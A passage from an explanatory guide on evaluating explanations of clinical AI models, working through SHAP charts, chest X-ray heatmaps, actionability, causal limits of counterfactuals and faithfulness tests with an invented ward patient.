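For the call to intensive care, the chart covers two of the six items on the list. The oxygen level and blood pressure may be missing because their effects cancel out. All the other inputs together contribute zero, but that total could include 6 points added by a low oxygen level and 6 points subtracted by a normal blood pressure. The night doctor would certainly want to know about the oxygen. A ward model probably never receives limits on treatment, so if the patient has decided against intensive care, no chart of this model can show it. The most a developer can do is state on the screen what information the model lacks.

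The line about respiratory rate is worth including even though the night doctor has already counted the patient's breaths. It shows that half of the extra risk comes from something the doctor has already taken into account, so the doctor should not treat the 34% as new evidence on top of the fast breathing.

The chart is much less useful for deciding on discharge, and redrawing it would not help. If the model predicts 24 hours ahead, as eCARTv5 does, it can give the team a reason not to send the patient home today, but whether the patient will cope at home next week depends on things the model was not built to predict. Because the model does not fit the decision, the reviewer should report this as a limit on the model's use rather than a defect in the explanation.

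### Explanations that are too simple to believe

A chart stripped of everything superfluous is quicker to read but may be less credible. Röber and colleagues showed Dutch clinicians a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and a transparent model made of short rules, each for the same simple example. Two clinicians admitted they might prefer the SHAP chart only because they already knew this kind of explanation. One asked whether the matter was really that simple. Another found such scores almost "not believable" for decisions that depend on many factors.

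Röber and colleagues warn that experienced clinicians may dismiss a simple chart altogether, reasoning that nobody would need AI if the answer were so easy. They also see a risk that clinicians will accept the chart too readily if it confirms their expectations, because it leaves out details that would have raised doubts.

Rule-based explanations made a prediction more believable, but two of the ten clinicians who discussed them thought a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. The objection to counterfactuals was partly about relevance. A counterfactual that changes a patient's respiratory rate to 18 in effect describes a different patient, and one interviewee asked why a doctor should consider that patient out of endless others.

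For the invented patient, a fourth line could make the chart more believable without making it much longer. If the model had 60 inputs, the line might read "57 other inputs, total 0, ranging from −6 to +6". This would show the doctor that the model had used more than three inputs, and that some of the others had pushed its output in opposite directions. A user study would need to test whether real clinicians find this more credible, since the doubts that Röber and colleagues report came from a few people looking at a toy example.

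### Rating the lines of a table

When the explanation is a table or a bar chart, clinicians can rate how relevant each line is to a specific decision. Suppose five doctors rate each line of the invented chart from 1 (no bearing on the decision to call intensive care) to 4 (essential).

| Line | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate, +12 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.8 |
| Lactate, +8 | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3.6 |
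| Length of stay, +4 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1.4 |

The means do not take account of how much each line contributes to the prediction. One way to include this is to call a line relevant if most of the doctors rate it 3 or 4, and then work out what share of the points belongs to relevant lines:

relevant share = Σ |φᵢ| over the relevant lines ÷ Σ |φᵢ| over all lines

Here φᵢ is the number of points for line i, and the vertical bars mean that points taken away count as much as points added. The share for the original chart is (12 + 8) / 24, or 83%. For the chart with 20 of its 24 points on length of stay, it is 4 / 24, or 17%.

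The relevant share is a convenient summary rather than an established measure, and it doesn't account for what the chart leaves out. A chart with the single line "respiratory rate, +12" would score 100%. The reviewer should also report coverage, which is two out of six items for the original chart. A low relevant share doesn't show whether the problem lies in the model or the explanation. If the model depends on length of stay, a faithful chart has to show it, and the developer should examine the model before changing the display.

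### Hit rate and overlap for images

For heatmaps, researchers usually compare the highlighted area with an outline drawn by a radiologist. The hit rate uses only the hottest point of each heatmap:

hit rate = (1/N) Σ hᵢ

N is the number of cases, and hᵢ is 1 if the hottest point of case i lies inside the outline and 0 otherwise. Three hits in four X-rays give a hit rate of 0.75.

Intersection over union, or IoU, uses the whole area:

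IoU = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside at least one of them

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a radiologist outlines the pneumonia on a patient's X-ray, and the outline covers 200 squares of a grid. The heatmap covers 300 squares, of which 100 lie inside the outline. The IoU is 100 / (200 + 300 − 100) = 0.25.

A heatmap has no natural edge, so someone has to choose how hot a square must be to count. With a stricter cut-off, the same heatmap might cover 120 squares, 90 of them inside the outline, and the IoU would rise to 90 / 230 = 0.39 without any change to the model or the explanation. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this effect on real X-rays. At a commonly used cut-off, one method drew boxes with a median size almost six times that of the radiologist's box. The IoU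 for a box that large cannot exceed about 0.17, wherever the box is placed.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for a single image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a heatmap for fluid around the lung whose hottest point was a hit but whose IoU was only 0.078.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

In the best-known comparison of this kind, Saporta and colleagues scored seven heatmap methods against outlines that two radiologists had drawn for ten findings on chest X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely one expert can be expected to match another. The team released the outlines as a dataset called CheXlocalize.

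The best combination used Grad-CAM. On average, its hit rate was 29% worse than the radiologists' and its IoU about a quarter worse, even though the main comparison left out X-rays on which the network had missed the finding. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Heatmaps could be poor even when the network's predictions were good. It recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, but the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. However, Grad-CAM's IoU was better than the radiologists' for two findings, one of them consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

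Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the networks or the heatmap methods caused the poor results. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, explain why the scores cannot distinguish these causes. They imagine a network that detects fractures only by a letter "R" printed on the X-ray. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the letter would never score a hit, while one that highlighted bones at random would sometimes score one by chance.

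Hit rate and IoU therefore measure what Lago and colleagues call plausibility. They measure relevance only if the outline marks what the decision depends on, and often it does not. Wienholt and colleagues note that radiologists tend to outline the whole enlarged heart, whereas heatmaps tend to highlight its edges. Doctors judge the size of a heart on an X-ray largely by its width, so the edges are arguably the most relevant part, but a heatmap that shows only the edges gets a low IoU.

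Scores can also be too high. Qiu moved the box around each heatmap's hot area, without changing its size, to a position that did not depend on the heatmap, such as the centre of the image. If the moved box scored as well as the original, the heatmap gave no information beyond where the finding usually lies. For enlarged hearts in one dataset, a fixed box met the test's lenient threshold every time. On CheXlocalize, standard heatmaps beat the moved boxes for only two or three findings, while radiologists did so for four to seven, depending on how Qiu scored them. A heatmap that fails this comparison has not been shown to be relevant to the particular patient, though it may be relevant to the disease.

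### What newer image models achieve

Wienholt and colleagues built a network that scores each small square of an X-ray separately and averages the scores, so its map shows exactly how much each square contributed. The map's hit rate on CheXlocalize was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on a conventional network and 0.814 for radiologists. The design sacrificed almost no diagnostic accuracy. In one X-ray that the model wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung, the map highlighted a chest tube, which is a treatment for that condition. This made the map very useful for finding the model's mistake, even though it was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

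General-purpose models can also point to a finding on request. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) told three of them which finding was present and asked for the grid square where it was most prominent. GPT-5, tested within a month of its release in August 2025, was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for GPT-4 and 11.9% for random guessing. Most of GPT-5's misses were in a plausible part of the body. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models that read both images and text still did adequately only at rough lesion detection, and much worse at judging lesion outlines. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) compares several models that write whole reports and mark a region for each finding, and reports low localisation accuracy for all of them on X-rays from an outside dataset.

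Some developers train models to draw outlines. *XFlow* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first finds the lungs, then decides whether the finding is present, draws a box around it and corrects the outline in up to four steps. In tests on six CheXlocalize findings, it drew more accurate outlines than the other models in the comparison. Three medical experts, who did not know where each outline came from, ranked its outlines close to the reference ones. Such an outline could help a clinician who needs to know where to look, but it comes from a model built to find lesions and does not explain any other model's diagnosis. If a supplier placed it beside the output of the invented X-ray model, it would look just as convincing even if that model had relied on the surgical drain.

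## Judging actionability

A clinician can agree that every line of an explanation is relevant and still not know what to do next. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, a paper on AI for diabetes, thyroid disease and related conditions, frames the question as whether a model's output can safely change a decision, such as whether to biopsy a thyroid nodule. People use "actionable" for at least four kinds of help with such decisions, and each needs different evidence.

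### Four kinds of help

| Kind of help | Invented example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| It prompts a check or test | The line "respiratory rate, +12" leads a nurse to count the breaths again | The result could change the plan |
| It supports accepting or rejecting the prediction | The new count is 16, so the doctor doubts the 34% | The model really relied on the old count |
| It points to a treatable cause | The raised lactate leads the doctor to stop metformin | Metformin raised the lactate, and stopping it helps |
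| It tells a patient what to change | "Lower your cholesterol" | Lowering it would reduce this patient's risk |

A false explanation does little harm if it only leads the doctor to repeat the count, but it could hurt the patient if it leads the doctor to change a treatment. If the new count is 16, the doctor should enter it and run the model again, because subtracting the chart's 12 points from the 34% would not give the correct new prediction.

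Tonekaboni and colleagues use "potential actionability" to cover most of this range, from checking on the patient to ordering laboratory tests or choosing an intervention. They also count making sense of the prediction as part of the clinician's work, and they give less weight to an explanation that teaches the clinician something about the model but doesn't affect that work. Because the criterion is so broad, a team that claims to meet it should state which action it means.

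Critical care clinicians in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022) wanted a model to highlight relevant data but leave the reasoning to them. A display that linked the model's uncertainty to particular vital signs could help them decide which signs to watch, or when to discount a prediction. They also warned that standard normal ranges are a poor guide for patients with chronic conditions. If a patient with lung disease always breathed 24 times a minute, a rate of 26 might not call for action.

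### What doctors and teachers would do

For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about what they would do with different kinds of information. The doctors imagined treating a hospital patient for whom an AI system had recommended a drug dose. They looked at a non-interactive mock patient record and thought aloud about how they would use each part. The researchers sorted both groups' answers into 12 categories of information and 60 types of action.

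Of the 60 actions, 13 take place inside the AI system, such as correcting an error in the data, and 17 take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague or collecting new data. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the output with other knowledge. Mental actions made up 2,190 of about 2,660 mentions. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, said "I think I would trust the application more", and admitted that this was not an active verb.

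Counting some mental actions is reasonable, since rejecting a prediction can change a patient's care. But if greater trust counts as an action, almost any persuasive explanation is actionable, including a false one. The totals also count how often the researchers applied their codes to 737 quotations, so they don't measure how often anyone acted. Studies therefore need to report mental actions separately.

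Much of the information people wanted was not about the model's reasoning. Information on how to get help with the system, including how long a reply would take, led to the most actions outside it. One doctor wanted drug prices, to judge whether patients could afford a treatment. A SHAP chart contains none of this, so a panel that calls a chart "not actionable" may be objecting to the lack of something like a phone number. Mansi and colleagues found that users did not distinguish the model from the explanation or the rest of the screen, so whoever runs the panel has to ask which of them a complaint is about.

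The catalogue is most useful for planning a review. The developer writes down which action each piece of information should lead to, then checks whether users take it. For the invented chart, the developer might expect the line about respiratory rate to lead to a new count of the patient's breaths. If most doctors phoned a colleague instead, a general rating of usefulness would not reveal it.

### Independent review under US law

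In the United States, decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes the fourth, which requires that the software be intended to let a health care professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations". It must not be intended that the professional rely primarily on the recommendations when making a diagnosis or treatment decision for an individual patient. The guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is a non-binding interpretation of a binding statute.

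According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A commentary in the National Law Review adds to this list information about the particular patient, including relevant unknowns. A feature attribution supplies only a small part of this information. The full list is closer than a feature attribution to what the Dutch clinicians interviewed by Röber and colleagues asked for unprompted.

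Another commentary in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is. This makes sense, because a doctor with only two minutes to spare cannot review much, however much information the software shows.

A supplier's claim that its explanations satisfy this criterion does not show that they are accurate or that they improve care. Software that meets all four criteria is not regulated as a device, so meeting them does not mean the FDA has approved it. A good explanation also cannot make up for failing another criterion. Software that analyses medical images remains a device, so the hypothetical X-ray model would be one however good its heatmaps were.

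### Five questions for each line

Five questions help decide whether a line of an explanation supports an action. The first two are unnecessary for a line that only prompts a check. The answers here are for the invented patient.

| | Respiratory rate, +12 | Lactate, +8 | Length of stay, +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone change it? | Yes | Yes, by treating what raised it | No |
| Does it cause the danger? | It is mainly a sign | It is mainly a sign | Not by itself |
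| Is acting on it feasible and safe? | Counting again is safe, sedation is not | It depends on the cause | There is nothing to do |
| Is there time? | Yes, a count takes a minute | Yes, a repeat test takes minutes | |
| Would the clinician have acted anyway? | Probably, at 26 breaths | Probably, if they had seen the result | |

Length of stay is not actionable, because nobody can undo the days already spent on the ward, and sending the patient home just to stop the count would make no sense. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) also uses length of stay as its example of a factor that offers no action. It recommends showing clinicians only highly relevant, actionable variables, with length of stay as optional context at most. It gives priority to causes that someone can modify, but acknowledges that other factors can still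 help. For instance, a long stay might remind a doctor to look for a hospital-acquired infection.

Their checklist has clinicians rate actionability on a four-point scale from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". A single rating could hide which kind of help a clinician has in mind. One doctor might give the respiratory rate the highest rating because it prompts a recount, while another gives it the lowest because it suggests no treatment. Asking about each kind of help separately would avoid this.

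Whether an input causes the danger is the hardest of the five questions, because nothing in an explanation of the model can answer it.

Whether an action is feasible and safe depends on the patient. A doctor in Mansi and colleagues' study pointed out that a patient who had not tolerated the drug gabapentin would need alternatives. Brankovic and colleagues ask that the change proposed by a counterfactual be clinically plausible. Changing a patient's age by 40 years is implausible, and a fall in respiratory rate from 26 to 18 breaths per minute is plausible only if something causes it.

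Which explanations are practical depends on how much time the user has. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals and examples of similar past patients would both overload clinicians in intensive care. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) studied the design of a model for a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich. The model predicted a dangerous shortage of blood to the brain over the next 48 hours, but a senior doctor there still wanted to judge within minutes whether to order an emergency scan. By contrast, a patient discussing cholesterol in a clinic can take weeks to decide.

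Clinicians may also have planned the same action before they saw the explanation. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) showed how easily a model can repeat what clinicians already suspect. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data generated by clinicians' own actions, with no measurements such as blood pressure. In 89% of comparisons, a model using the first day's charges ranked a patient who died in hospital as higher risk than one who survived. That is close to published results for models with the full record, so what doctors order evidently reveals a good deal about how worried they are.

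The simplest check is to have reviewers write down their next step before they see the explanation. If the night doctor has already written "count again, repeat lactate, call intensive care", the invented chart has led to no new action. It may still have made the doctor faster or more certain, but the team would have to measure that.

### Why a lower score may not mean a safer patient

A sedative could lower a model's output by slowing patients' breathing, without making anyone safer. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have an infection, which makes fast breathing more common. Of the infected patients, 40% deteriorate, compared with 5% of the others, regardless of how fast they breathe.

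| | Patients | With infection | Deteriorate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 240 | 160 | 64 + 4 = 68 | 28% |
| Normal breathing | 760 | 40 | 16 + 36 = 52 | 7% |

A model that uses only the respiratory rate would correctly predict a 28% risk for a patient who is breathing fast. A counterfactual explanation could add that the risk would be 7% with normal breathing, which is what the model would predict. But if a sedative slowed the breathing of all 240 patients and did no harm of its own, the same 68 would deteriorate because they would still have their infections.

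In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates

P(deterioration | normal breathing) = 7%

which is the risk among patients who happen to be breathing normally. A doctor who wants to change the breathing needs to know

P(deterioration | do(normal breathing)) = 12%

which is the risk if someone made all 1,000 patients breathe normally. It is the same 120 deteriorations in 1,000 as if nobody had intervened.

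A feature attribution has the same limit as a counterfactual, because it divides the model's prediction among the inputs. More exact Shapley values would not help. Adding infection as an input would solve the problem here, but only because nothing else in the example affects both breathing and deterioration. Adding inputs can even hide a real effect. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, its attribution may be zero in a model that also has blood pressure as an input.

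Bienefeld and colleagues encountered this problem in Zurich with their model, which used creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. A clinician who entered a lower creatinine value would see the score fall and might conclude that improving kidney function would protect the brain. The researchers warn against this conclusion because the model had learned only correlations.

### A 15% reduction from lower cholesterol

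Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, showed ten clinicians several kinds of explanation for models of heart disease. One was the counterfactual that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would lower risk by 15%. The clinicians liked counterfactuals for counselling patients, and one said, "I can tell the patient what to change".

The 15% in the statement could be a relative reduction or a reduction in percentage points. If a patient's risk is 20%, the first would bring it to 17% and the second to 5%. The statement also omits how the patient should lower the cholesterol and over how many years the benefit would appear.

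Hossain and colleagues' main dataset records whether 303 patients from Cleveland had heart disease when doctors examined them. A model built on it can estimate whether someone has the disease now. Entering a lower cholesterol value gives the model's prediction for a different patient with that level, but it cannot show how many heart attacks this patient would avoid by taking a statin. The team reports no test of the causal claim.

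To support the advice, a researcher would have to specify the treatment, the kind of patient, the outcome and the period. For example, the question might be how a statin affects the risk of a heart attack over five years in people like this patient. The best evidence would be a trial that assigned such people at random to the statin or a placebo. Random assignment would make smoking, diet and everything else that affects the heart similar in both groups on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 20% to 17%, the trial would need about 2,600 people in each group.

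Without a trial, researchers could follow people who did and did not start treatment and adjust for the differences between them, but they could never be sure they had measured every difference. They could also compare people with and without gene variants that keep cholesterol low. This avoids many lifestyle differences, but it estimates the effect of lifelong lower cholesterol, which may be larger than the effect of a few years of treatment.

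Statin trials have shown that lowering LDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks, so the general advice is sound. But a clinician who quotes the model's 15% to a patient is giving a figure that the trials do not support. The same software could produce an equally fluent sentence about an input that has no effect on the heart.

### Algorithmic recourse

Some researchers define actionability as the ability to change an outcome, as Mansi and colleagues note. Work on algorithmic recourse takes this approach and looks for the easiest way for a person to get a different result from a model. A typical case is an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. The method looks for the change δ that minimises

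cost(δ), subject to f(x + δ) ≤ t and δ ∈ A

Here x is the person's data, f is the predicted risk, t is the threshold and A is the set of permitted changes. Without A, a counterfactual could depend on lowering the person's age. In a hospital, A would exclude changes to age and to days already spent on the ward.

This version treats the inputs as if each could change alone. Causal recourse replaces x + δ with the data the person would have after an action, including anything else the action would change. These data are calculated from a model of how the inputs affect one another.

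Suppose a man has a predicted risk of 13% and wants to reach 10%. The model adds 0.2 points for each kilogram of weight and 0.3 for each unit of blood pressure. If he changes only his weight, he has to lose 15 kg. But if each kilogram lost also lowers his blood pressure by one unit, his predicted risk falls by 0.5 points per kilogram, and he needs to lose only 6 kg. This advice is more realistic, provided that someone knows how weight affects blood pressure in people like him.

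Even causal recourse is meant to change the model's output. This suits a loan applicant, because the output decides whether the bank lends the money. But a patient wants to stay well, and a lower risk score does not guarantee that. If a model uses temperature, paracetamol can lower the score by bringing down a fever, while the infection continues and the patient is no safer.

### Actionability as reduced uncertainty

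Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, propose measuring the actionability of a model by how much it reduces uncertainty compared with a clinician's judgement alone. They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible diagnoses, and p is the probability of each. Actionability is then

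Δ = H₀ − Hₘ

where H₀ is the entropy of the clinicians' probabilities and Hₘ that of the model's, and the result is averaged over the test patients. The researchers would get the clinicians' probabilities by asking a sample of them to assess the same cases. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but base 2 expresses the result in bits.

Suppose a doctor thinks that infection and metformin are equally likely to have raised the invented patient's lactate. Two equal probabilities have an entropy of 1 bit. A second invented model then gives infection 90% and metformin 10%:

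Hₘ = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

Δ = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531

The model has removed about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. The formula does not include the true diagnosis, so the model still scores 0.53 if metformin was the cause. If it always gave infection 100%, it would score a full bit for every such patient. Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well and be "confidently wrong". They also note that a useful model may increase uncertainty, for example by raising the probability of a disease that the doctor had almost ruled out. Moving from 95/5 to 70/30 scores about −0.6, even if it leads to the test that finds the disease.

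One remedy is to score the probability that the model gives to the true diagnosis. Compared with 50/50, giving 90% to the right answer gains log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits, and giving it to the wrong answer loses 2.32. If the model is right nine times out of ten when it gives 90%, the average gain is

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53

which equals the reduction in entropy. If it is right only six times out of ten, the average is a loss of about 0.42 bits, although Ehrmann and colleagues' measure still gives 0.53. Their measure can therefore be trusted only for a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right. They intend it as an early filter, before anyone evaluates calibration, but it would be safer to check calibration first.

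They propose a similar calculation for treatment, using the probabilities of the patient's possible future states. The printed formula for the model, −Σ p₀ log pₘ, mixes the two sets of probabilities and can never be smaller than H₀, so no model could score above zero. It is probably a misprint for −Σ pₘ log pₘ. Even with that correction, a treatment after which 90% of patients recover would score the same as one after which 90% die.

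In addition to their own measure, Ehrmann and colleagues recommend net benefit, which weighs a model's correct alarms against its false ones, for the final stages of evaluation. They consider it the best single measure of clinical usefulness. Their proposal is for evaluating models. To adapt it to explanations, a team could ask doctors to estimate the probability of the diagnosis after seeing the prediction and again after seeing the explanation, then score both estimates against the confirmed diagnosis.

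### Explanations or instructions

Bienefeld and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 112 people in Zurich, all but four of them clinicians. The developers had added SHAP values to help clinicians understand the model. One senior doctor thought the chart of risk factors known at admission made sense, but had no use for the display of how other factors' contributions changed over time, saying "I am not a mathematician". The doctor wanted to know what staff had done on the day the risk rose, and whether mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull, would reduce that risk. Bienefeld and colleagues concluded that clinicians wanted clinical plausibility, whereas developers wanted to make the model interpretable. But the mannitol question concerns the effect of a treatment, and a plausible answer to it could still be wrong.

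Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger a deterioration alert. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, rather than routine figures. One nurse said that the risk of a long stay was already well understood, so showing it added little. Rahman also co-wrote the checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, which drew on this research, so the two sources' agreement about length of stay is not independent evidence. Three participants wanted the alert to analyse the likely reason for the deterioration, such as sepsis, and participants also suggested that it propose specific tests.

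In *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) want to shift attention from explainability to actionability. They argue that alerts will be more useful with practical guidelines on how to respond, and cite Bienefeld and colleagues as evidence that SHAP values do not lead to action. Bienefeld and colleagues do support that criticism of SHAP, but they recommend combining interpretability with clinical plausibility, not giving up explanations. Kim and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the alert software, are running a trial in four Korean hospitals, with results due in 2027. The trial compares the software with usual care, so it will not show whether guidelines work better than explanations.

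The main objection to replacing explanations with instructions is that an instruction to treat needs more evidence than a prediction does. A model may correctly predict that a patient is in danger without containing any information about which drug would help. Clinicians seem aware of this. A senior doctor in Rahman's study would trust the tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. The clinicians in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* likewise wanted to draw their own conclusions. Clinicians also couldn't carry out the independent review described in the US statute if an instruction came with no stated basis.

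Kim and colleagues' argument is good when the alert recommends a check. If an alert on the invented patient read "repeat the observations and call a doctor to the bedside", the nurse could follow it safely without knowing which inputs had raised the score. But if the alert recommended giving a litre of fluid, the doctor would need to know why, and the hospital would need evidence that fluid helps patients like this one.

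## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

Clinicians who use an explanation to accept or reject a prediction assume that the explanation describes the model correctly, and they usually have no way to check. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 evaluation with staff who treat heart disease, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart that ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, as most important: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". The chart could have matched the clinician's expectations even if the model had relied on something else.

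Faithfulness tests come before expert review. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) report in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* that only 5% of 102 medical imaging papers in their ongoing review evaluated explanations both by computation and with physicians.

### Four combinations

An explanation can be faithful or not, and plausible or not. The table gives an invented example of each combination for the ward model.

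| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model relies on fast breathing, and the chart credits fast breathing | The model adds 8 points because someone ordered a lactate test, and the chart credits a normal lactate |
| **Unfaithful** | The model relies on how often nurses took observations, but the chart credits fast breathing | The model relies on fast breathing, but the chart credits the bed number |

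The chart that attributes a prediction to a normal lactate is useful because it exposes a bad model, while the chart that wrongly attributes one to fast breathing hides a bad model. The chart that attributes a prediction to the bed number may lead a doctor to reject a sound prediction because of a fault in the explanation software.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, notes that an unreasonable explanation may point to a flaw in the model or in the explanation method. A doctor can't tell which is at fault by looking at an implausible chart. Without a faithfulness test, a developer doesn't know which to repair.

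### Removing the inputs that rank highest

A deletion test checks whether the inputs an explanation ranks highest really matter most to the model:

1. Rank the inputs by the size of their contributions.
2. Replace the top input with a neutral value and run the model again.
3. Replace the next one as well, and continue until none is left.
4. Repeat the process in random order and compare how fast the output falls.

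The invented patient's chart ranks respiratory rate first, lactate second and length of stay third. Without respiratory rate, the model predicts 20%. Without lactate as well, it predicts 14%, and without all three it predicts the average of 10%. Three inputs can be removed in six orders. The last row of the table shows the area under each curve, which here is the curve's average height when straight lines join the points.

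| Inputs removed | Chart's order | Reverse order | Average of all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 24.7% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Area | 18.7 | 24.0 | 21.1 |

The chart's order has the smallest area of the six, 2.4 points below the average, so it passes. But a chart that ranked the inputs at random would do equally well one time in six, so a team needs results from many patients before it can conclude much.

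Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, ran the test on whole sets of scans. They removed the regions each heatmap ranked highest and tracked the model's performance instead of one patient's risk. Their measure is

ΔAUPC = area for random removal − area for removal in the heatmap's order

A positive value means that the heatmap found regions the model needed, and zero means that it did no better than chance.

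The test checks only the order of the inputs, so the curve would have been identical if the invented chart had read +20, +3 and +1, even though all three numbers would have been wrong. The test can also miss an input that the record contains twice. If a nurse's count and a bedside monitor both supply the respiratory rate, removing one may barely change the output because the model still has the other.

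The choice of neutral value is also a problem. No living patient has a respiratory rate of zero, and a scan with blacked-out patches resembles nothing the model saw in training, so the output may fall just because the input is unusual. Jin and colleagues used zero for brain scans and an average value for knee scans. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) instead started from a completely blurred image and restored the pixels that each heatmap rated highest, to see how soon the classifier recovered. This avoids blacked-out patches, but a half-blurred scan is also unusual. On one of the paper's two measures, random masks sometimes scored better than established heatmap methods.

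### Randomising the model's weights

A developer can test whether a heatmap depends on what a neural network learned in training by replacing the network's weights, which store what it learned, with random numbers. The developer makes a heatmap with the trained network, randomises the last layer, makes the heatmap again, and works back through the earlier layers in the same way. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned about pneumonia, so the heatmap ought to change. If it stays much the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned in those layers. It may trace the edges of the ribs and lungs, which would look convincing on any chest X-ray.

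When Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018, two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM, failed it. Their heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers.

The invented ward model might consist of decision trees, which have no weights to randomise. Its developer could instead shuffle the outcomes among the patients in the training data, train a new model and apply the same explanation method to it. If respiratory rate still received 12 points, something would be wrong with the method.

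Only failure is informative in this test. A method passes if its explanations change, even if they change from one wrong answer to another.

### Matching the model's predictions

When an explanation makes its own prediction, a developer can count how often that prediction matches the model's. Many papers call this rate "fidelity". Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, measured it at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, before ten clinicians rated the explanations. Their model used gradient boosting to predict whether a patient with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital or could go home. SHAP explanations matched the model's prediction in all 50 cases. AraucanaXAI, which fits a small decision tree around each patient, matched it in 48.

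The perfect score for SHAP is no evidence that its individual numbers are right. SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction, so a total that didn't match would indicate a software error or rounding. Suppose someone swapped two of the invented patient's contributions:

10 (average) + 4 (respiratory rate) + 8 (lactate) + 12 (length of stay) = 34

The total still matches perfectly. It would also match if the chart gave all 24 points to the bed number.

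The trees' agreement with the model in 48 of 50 cases is somewhat informative, because a tree can disagree with the model. In the other two cases, the tree reached the opposite answer, so it could not explain the model's prediction. Even when the answers matched, the tree may have reached its answer for different reasons. For example, a tree that split on how often nurses took observations might agree with a model that used respiratory rate, since the two tend to rise together.

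The 96% figure also depends on which cases the team chose. Half of the 50 were cases the model had got wrong, a far higher share than a hospital would normally see, so the figure may not hold for ordinary patients. If a model predicted "home" for nine patients in ten, a tree that always predicted "home" would match it 90% of the time, so a reviewer should ask for that baseline.

Matching only the final category can hide large differences in probability. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, therefore used two measures on four public health datasets. One is the share of patients for whom the explanation and the model reach the same category. The other compares probabilities:

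score fidelity = 1 − |model's probability − explanation's probability|

The ward model gives the invented patient 34%, and the small tree that imitates it gives 31%, so the score is 0.97. For SHAP applied to a random forest, Qureshi and colleagues got 1.000 on every dataset, and they warn readers to treat this as an expected property of the pairing, not as evidence that SHAP is better than LIME. Support for the individual numbers then comes from the algorithm, which can calculate exact Shapley values for trees once someone has chosen a rule for missing inputs.

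LIME averaged between 0.79 and 0.89. Its score of 0.83 for diabetic eye disease means that its probabilities were off by 17 percentage points on average. On that dataset, LIME reached the same category as the model for only 54% of patients.

### Repeating the explanation

Some explanation methods use random samples, so running them twice on the same patient and model can give different results. If the 12 points for respiratory rate became 5 on the second run, neither number would be very reliable. A larger sample usually fixes this. A developer can also rerun SHAP with a different group of comparison patients to see how much the numbers depend on that choice.

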